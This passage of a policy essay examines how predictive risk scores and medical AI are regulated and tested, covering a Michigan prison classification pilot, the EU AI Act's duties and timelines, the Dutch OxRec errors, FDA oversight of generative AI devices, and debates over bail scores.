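The system helps assign prisoners to one of four security levels. According to *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026), the level affects how freely prisoners can move, how closely staff supervise them and which activities they can join. Prisoners at lower levels have more access to vocational training and higher education. The present system uses information staff collect at scheduled intervals, while the new one will use continuously updated data.

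The department expects the new system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, but its announcement does not show how it calculated that figure, which could mean very different things. If the present system has an AUC of 0.60, a 30% increase in the AUC would raise it to 0.78, a large improvement, while a 30% increase in the system's advantage over guessing would raise it only to 0.63. The figure could also refer to positive predictive value. In that case, if 10 of every 100 prisoners flagged now become violent, 13 of every 100 flagged by the new system would, and the other 87 flags would still be wrong.

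Cartwright found that the announcement also left out what information the system uses, whether staff can override it and how the department will check for bias. The announcement did not describe the classification tool as AI, although Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI, so readers can't tell whether the tool is a points table or something more complex.

The department says it will use the pilot to find out how well the system works before deciding whether to expand it. Testing first is sensible, but the results will be hard to interpret if the new supervision levels take effect during the pilot, because closer supervision may prevent the violence that the score predicted. The department could first run a silent trial, in which it records scores without acting on them.

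### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. One is assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending on behalf of law enforcement. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so these rules can cover probation services and prisons (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The list also includes tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law.

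The EU AI Act bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will offend. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) note in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* that OxRec would be illegal if no human were involved in the assessment.

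Most duties for permitted high-risk systems fall on the provider, the organization that develops a system or has it built and puts it into use under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act. The table shows how four of the main duties would have applied to OxRec if they had been in force in 2018.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Possible effect on OxRec |
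|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, and test the system before use against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | Testing the program itself could have exposed the swapped formulas |
| Data quality | Use data that suit the people and place concerned, and examine them for bias | The provider would have had to justify using Swedish prison data for Dutch suspects |
| Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | Officers would have received figures on how well the score predicted |
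| Human oversight | Enable users to understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance and override it | The training podcast's comparison of officers' judgement to a coin toss would have been hard to defend |

The data rules also require providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A company that trains a risk score to predict arrests would have to record that it uses arrest as a proxy for crime, and a regulator could then see that assumption.

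The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a risk score and does not require evidence that people make better decisions with the score than without it. A tool that made no difference to outcomes, like the PSA in Dane County, could meet all four duties.

### Who does the checking?

For most high-risk uses, including those in law enforcement and justice, the provider assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* describes this procedure as "internal control". According to the European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the provider has to:

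- verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
- examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies;
- verify that the development process and the plans for monitoring match that documentation.

Independent assessors, called notified bodies, examine many medical devices and some biometric systems, such as facial recognition. They don't approve reoffending scores, though the Commission can later extend outside assessment to them. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn, the provider can exempt changes by describing them in advance.

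Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* notes. That assessment might have prompted questions about whether OxRec's neighbourhood score discriminated, but it would be less likely to uncover a coding error.

The Act comes closer than the American rules to requiring the check that OxRec lacked. Its duties apply to the system that staff use, not just to the published formula, so a provider could not rely only on a validation study that researchers ran in their own software. But the probation service itself would probably have been the provider, and so would have certified its own work.

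The service's record under existing law gives little reason to trust self-assessment. EU data protection law already required a formal assessment of the privacy risks of tools that profile people, but the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service had not produced one for OxRec or any of its three tools for sexual offences.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, and enforcing the original date would have raised costs.

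| System | Date when the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New law enforcement or justice system | 2 December 2027 |
| Existing system with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Existing system for public authorities, otherwise unchanged | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling has applied since February 2025, including to older systems.

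The inspectorate gives 2030 as the date for OxRec to meet the full duties, because the tool was already in use. It also wants the service to refit the model to Dutch data. If the service did this after 2 December 2027, the refit might count as a significant design change, and the full duties would then apply at once. An agency could avoid them until 2030 by leaving an outdated formula alone, so the transition rule may discourage needed improvements to old tools.

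### Is a simple formula AI?

These dates matter for OxRec only if it is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and can infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to. The inspectorate and the probation service agree that OxRec does not learn while in use, so the dispute is mainly about what "infer" means.

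The inspectorate argues that OxRec does infer, because a computer found its weights from past cases with known outcomes, which is also how developers build many machine learning models. Bijlsma and colleagues find this argument persuasive at first sight, but examine two objections.

The Commission's guidelines exclude very simple prediction systems, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. This exclusion probably does not apply to OxRec, because it combines many facts about a person in a way that no simple average could reproduce.

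The more serious objection is that the computer found only the weights in OxRec, while researchers chose the inputs and the form of the equation. A neural network can also find patterns that nobody specified, for example that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. On a narrow reading of "infer", only the neural network would count as AI.

But this distinction would also exclude some methods that computer scientists routinely call machine learning. For example, Naive Bayes, which is common in spam filters, only estimates weights within a structure that people chose. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that whether a method counts as statistics or machine learning depends partly on the field and the purpose. OxRec's purpose is to predict what individuals will do, which fits the Act's definition. The Commission's non-binding guidelines also support a broad reading.

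The inspectorate treated the service's three tools for sexual offences differently because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this reasoning, since those tools are also based on statistical research. They think the Act's exception for human-made rules was meant for software such as a database that sorts customers by their last purchase. They also point out that staff can fill in some risk tools on paper, in which case no machine is involved and the Act does not apply.

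A broad reading could bring even ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, at least where the use is on the high-risk list. A narrow reading would exempt formulas that can affect whether someone goes to prison, even though the Act lists that use as high-risk. The narrow reading seems harder to justify for criminal justice, where most tools are simple formulas. A programmer can swap two formulas by mistake, as happened with OxRec, whether a computer or a committee chose the weights.

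Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the definition. Until it does, supervisors in the 27 member states may reach different conclusions about the same kind of tool.

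## Should stronger proof be required before deployment?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the usual US route to market for medical devices requires evidence that people make better decisions with a learned model than without it. The argument for demanding more proof has four premises:

1. A bad tool does serious harm that is hard to reverse.
2. The usual tests on past cases are a poor guide to how a tool will perform in use.
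3. Better tests exist at a cost that institutions can bear.
4. Correcting a tool after release is slow.

All four hold for some tools, but each also faces a serious objection.

### Waiting can also do harm

A person jailed because of a wrong score can lose a job or a home, and correcting the score later will not restore either. But delay can do equally irreversible harm, since patients die without a device that would have saved them while its maker runs a trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems, warned the FDA that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients.

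Whether to wait depends on how likely the tool is to work and how soon someone would withdraw it if it didn't. Suppose a device saves 50 lives a year if it works and costs 50 a year if it does not, and a trial to find out takes two years. Requiring the trial first costs 100 lives if the device works. Releasing it at once costs 50 lives for every year that a bad device stays in use. If *p* is the probability that the device works and *T* is the number of years a bad one would stay in use, immediate release costs fewer lives on average when

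50 × *T* × (1 − *p*) < 100 × *p*, or *p* > *T*/(*T* + 2)

If *T* is two years, release is better whenever the device is more likely than not to work. If *T* is eight years, about as long as the OxRec errors lasted, release is better only if the probability that the device works exceeds 80%. The objection is therefore strong for a promising device that is closely monitored and weak for a tool that nobody monitors. Dane County's results suggest that courts would have lost little by waiting for evidence on the PSA.

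### Do the usual tests really mislead?

Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in most hospitals than in its developer's tests. Defenders of current practice can reply that this case is famous because the model failed. Google's eye-screening network stayed accurate in Thailand, and companies have recalled only about 6% of AI devices. If most tools perform as tested, stronger proof would mostly confirm what developers already knew.

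But the premise doesn't require most tools to fail. A test is also a poor guide if it can't show which tools will fail, and the five Epic models with pooled independent results suggest that the company's tests couldn't show this. In Epic's own tests, the end-of-life index did best and the readmission model did worst, but the end-of-life index lost far more accuracy in independent tests. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have trusted the wrong model most, though five models are too few to establish a general rule.

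### What better tests cost

Some checks take little effort. Testing OxRec's program on a few dozen invented people would have exposed its errors, and the silent trial of the kidney-scan model took about five months. A randomized trial can show that a tool helps people, which these checks cannot, but MASAI needed more than 100,000 women. A small company may be unable to pay for a trial that size, and may replace its software before the results arrive.

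Trials don't always have to be so large or so separate from ordinary work. Dane County, for example, tested the PSA while introducing it. Hundreds of hospitals can use the results of one good trial, although each would still need a silent trial. This makes the cost easiest to justify for widely used tools, which can also do the most damage. A county with too few cases for a trial could join with others or choose a tool that has already been through one.

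### Why not fix mistakes after release?

Software is easier to change than a drug or an artificial hip, so one could argue that regulators should put their effort into monitoring. The Dutch probation service corrected OxRec's swapped formulas within months of the inspectorate's warning, but the errors had gone unnoticed for seven years before that.

Existing reporting systems are poorly suited to detecting such errors. The American Hospital Association pointed out to the FDA that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injury or death. A model that has slowly become less accurate may not clearly fit any of them. The association suggested adding fields for unstable results and for differences between a model's training data and the patients it is now used on.

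Companies also have less reason to look for problems once a product is on sale, because they no longer need a good study to win approval and a bad result can only reduce sales. This seems the best reason to require evidence before release, or to make approvals expire.

### Approvals that expire

Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins University and a co-author of the recall study by Lee and colleagues, says in Optometry Times' *Study suggests association between publicly traded companies selling AI-enabled medical devices* (2025) that regulators should either require human studies before clearance or issue "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". The study itself suggests clearances that lapse without confirmatory data.

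Dai's case relies partly on the link between recalls and missing clinical validation, which is too uncertain to show that missing studies cause recalls. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that link, because an expiry date gives the company a reason to finish the study: it loses the right to sell if it does nothing.

Drug regulation shows why it matters whether an approval continues or expires by default. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company confirm its benefit. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed approved until 2023 because the FDA had to go through a process to withdraw approval. If the approval had expired automatically, the company would have had to justify keeping the drug on sale.

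A weakness of expiry dates is that users who depend on a tool will ask for more time. The Dutch service kept using OxRec for seven months after the first warning because officers relied on it. A regulator could reduce this pressure by requiring each institution to plan from the start how it would work without the tool.

### Duties scaled to risk

Industry groups argue that one rule for every product would waste effort. AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, the two main US trade groups for device makers, objected to draft FDA guidance that they said treated simple AI devices like complex ones, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. MedTech Dive reports that device companies have also opposed universal monitoring requirements and asked the FDA to use its existing rules.

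Scaling duties to risk makes sense, because software that sharpens an image needs less evidence than software that decides who gets treatment. But the principle doesn't determine what the riskiest devices should have to prove, so someone could accept it and still agree with Dai about those devices. The claim that existing rules are enough is harder to defend, because most AI devices have reached the market under those rules without a traceable trial. In Al-Faruque (2025), *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, AdvaMed takes that position and the American College of Radiology replies that the FDA needs to update its pathways.

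### Approving updates in advance

Approving a model once is not enough if its maker keeps changing it. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves future updates in advance. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must reach. Updates that stay within the plan then need no new application. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

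AdvaMed wants the FDA to make full use of these plans so that patients get improvements sooner, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A plan can also make updates safer, because it commits the company to a pass mark before anyone has seen the results.

The protection an update plan gives depends on its test. Suppose a plan allows an update to an X-ray network if the new version finds at least 90 of 100 known tumours. A version whose true sensitivity had fallen to 85% would still have about a one in ten chance of passing. If the test had 1,000 tumours and the pass mark stayed at 90%, that version would almost never pass. The plan should also require new test cases for each update.

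### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

Generative models, such as chatbots, are harder to test because they accept almost any input and can answer the same question in different ways. The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI by autumn 2026, but none was generative, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA asks how it should evaluate such devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from 18 August 2026.

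The paper grades a device by how independently it acts and how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence. The first two examples below come from Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the other two are invented.

| Level of independence | Example |
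|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A score for the risk of a future heart problem |
| Directs someone to act | Advice to a patient to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | A prescription that a doctor must approve |
| Acts entirely on its own | A change of insulin dose without human approval |

A chatbot can move between levels during one conversation, starting with general information and ending with instructions. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognize a bad answer.

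The paper models evaluation before sale on the way doctors qualify. A device would first undergo standard tests of medical knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as with real patients' past questions, a silent trial or a prospective study. The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require.

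Lenz raises the more basic problem that the paper does not explain how a company can decide what counts as an acceptable output for a device whose outputs vary. The company needs to decide this before it can set a pass mark.

### Less proof in exchange for more monitoring

The paper's most important question for this debate is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. To monitor a device, companies might repeat the standard tests at intervals or have clinicians review samples of its answers. According to Lenz, the agency has offered makers of other devices a similar trade but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

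Reviewing samples would catch common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 500 conversations, and clinicians review 100 conversations a month. They would have an 18% chance of seeing a case in the first month. By the rule of three, they would need to review about 1,500 conversations, which would take 15 months, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a month, it would have given dangerous advice about 1,500 times by then. Monitoring can replace some proof before release, but only if the samples are large enough to detect the relevant harm.

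Updates can also come from outside the device maker. Many devices will rely on a foundation model from another developer, who may change it without consulting the device maker. A change control plan covers the updates the device maker expects, so it may not cover these changes. The FDA asks how device makers could detect them, and suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models.

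An FDA pilot programme called TEMPO already exempts selected companies from authorization before sale while they collect data from real-world use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

### What commenters asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters gave competing advice. Hospitals and doctors' groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

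The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging devices by independence and consequence, but does not want the grid to become a new legal classification. It fears that small differences in how companies describe their devices could greatly change their legal duties, so companies would design products to fall into the less demanding categories. It asks for clear criteria with worked examples. It also objects to the word "competency", because passing tests on particular tasks does not show a general ability like a doctor's. This last objection supports stricter testing, since a device would need evidence for each task it performs.

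The Chamber also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a later appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is sound, but only if patients wait for the appointment, so a company should have to show that they do.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the paper's attention to monitoring. Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, which is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools they use. Splitting the work seems unavoidable, because the maker can compare results across hospitals and repair the model, but a hospital is more likely to notice that its staff have started leaving a field blank or that its images are in a new format. The AHA has suggested that the FDA could speed up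 clearance for makers that submit detailed monitoring plans, according to 24x7.

The paper does not change FDA policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA was still planning its policy on 3 November 2026, when *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) described the comments. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years.

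### Calls to abandon predictive scores

Courts have no equivalent of the FDA. Some critics want courts to stop using risk scores altogether, rather than test them better. In 2018 more than 100 civil-rights and community groups signed a statement opposing the use of risk scores in bail decisions. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organization that had promoted the tools for years, withdrew its support in 2020 because it no longer believed they could be part of a fair system.

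In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make a broader case against systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then base decisions on the predictions. They selected eight important examples, including COMPAS, and found that the same objections applied to all of them. Some of these objections are familiar from courts and hospitals, such as proxy labels, distribution shift and accurate predictions that don't improve decisions. They also argue that many social outcomes are hard to predict, and that giving people a real chance to contest their scores removes much of the systems' promised efficiency.

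They conclude that redesign would not easily solve these problems, so developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful. They are demanding proof as much as calling for abolition. Unlike Dai's demand, theirs would not be met by a larger study that measured the wrong outcome.

The main objection to requiring stronger proof is that judges without a risk score still predict, and often predict badly. Critics of the scores can answer that courts could rely less on prediction. Courts can send reminders to everyone with a hearing, or release everyone facing certain minor charges. This answer is persuasive for minor cases but less so for serious violence, where few people would accept release without any judgement about danger.

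### Proposition 25

Other reformers defend bail scores as better than unaided judgement or cash bail, which can keep people in jail because they are poor. Arnold Ventures' *Risk Assessments, When Paired with Appropriate Policies, Can Contribute Significantly* (2019) accepts that criminal justice data are biased but argues that scores can help when courts combine them with policies that favour release. It cites a study of more than 175,000 defendants in New York City, which found that targeted use of a hypothetical score could reduce both detention and racial disparities. This is weaker evidence than the Dane County trial because the study did not observe judges using the score and Arnold Ventures developed the PSA.

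In 2018, California passed a law that would have abolished cash bail and made risk scores central to decisions about release. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law, known on the ballot as Proposition 25, leaving cash bail in place. The result doesn't show how many Californians distrusted the scores, because the law's opponents had different aims. Bail companies wanted to keep cash bail, while Human Rights Watch objected to both cash bail and the scores.

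In 2023, Illinois ended cash bail without making release depend on a risk score. Judges there may consult a risk tool but can't deny release based on its score alone. Reformers who defend scores as the alternative to cash bail therefore also need to show that courts do better with scores than with a system like Illinois's.

### When is a human the right comparison?

Comparing a tool with people is fair when the tool takes over a decision or changes how people make it. The comparison should cover similar cases and give each kind of mistake the same weight whether the tool or a person makes it.

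Outperforming human judgment doesn't justify deploying a tool that only advises people and leaves results unchanged. Suppose judges make the wrong decision in 35% of cases, a score would be wrong in 30%, and judges who see the score are still wrong in 35%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the score beats judges, although defendants are no better off overall. The relevant comparison is between judges with the score and judges without it.

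A tool that only matches existing practice on outcomes can still be worth using if it has another benefit, such as saving work. In the MASAI trial, for example, AI saved radiologists much of their reading. The PSA did not save work in Dane County, where staff had to calculate the scores and the commissioner still held every hearing.

Comparing a tool only with current practice can make it look better than it is. A court should also compare an expensive tool with the best simple alternative, such as the two-input formula that matched COMPAS.

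### Four ways to regulate

| Design | Evidence needed before use | If no further evidence appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | A study showing better decisions or outcomes | Nobody uses the tool | Useful tools arrive late |
| Conditional approval | Checked code and a good silent trial | Permission ends on a fixed date | Users press for extensions |
| Monitoring only | Ordinary tests on past cases | Use continues | Nobody may look for problems |
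| Prohibition | None would be enough | Nobody uses the tool | A worse practice may continue |

Conditional approval seems the best choice for most scores that judges or doctors use as advice. It requires the cheap checks immediately and lets the expensive study run during use. Dane County shows that the timing could work. If the county had received five-year approval when the trial began in mid-2017, the two-year follow-up of the last cases would have ended about six months before renewal. The county would then have had to show a benefit, which the trial did not find.

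For this to work, the regulator has to set the required result in advance and insist on a comparison group. A hospital that gives a tool to every ward on the same day may never learn whether it helped. Introducing the tool in randomly chosen wards first would provide the comparison and limit the damage if the tool were bad.

Proof before use is more appropriate when a device acts on its own and a mistake could kill, because no clinician can intervene. Monitoring alone is enough where mistakes are minor and easy to see, as with software that sorts appointment requests. Monitoring alone is a poor choice for bail scores, because a court cannot observe what wrongly detained people would have done if released.

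A ban makes sense when the available records cannot support the decision. For example, a score fitted to drug arrests may mostly predict where police patrol, and testing it longer against the same arrests would not correct that. A ban can also cover only one use of a score. A state could let courts use a low score as a reason for release but forbid them to use a high one as a reason for detention. Most mistakes would then be releases of people who should have stayed in jail, which courts can at least observe and count.
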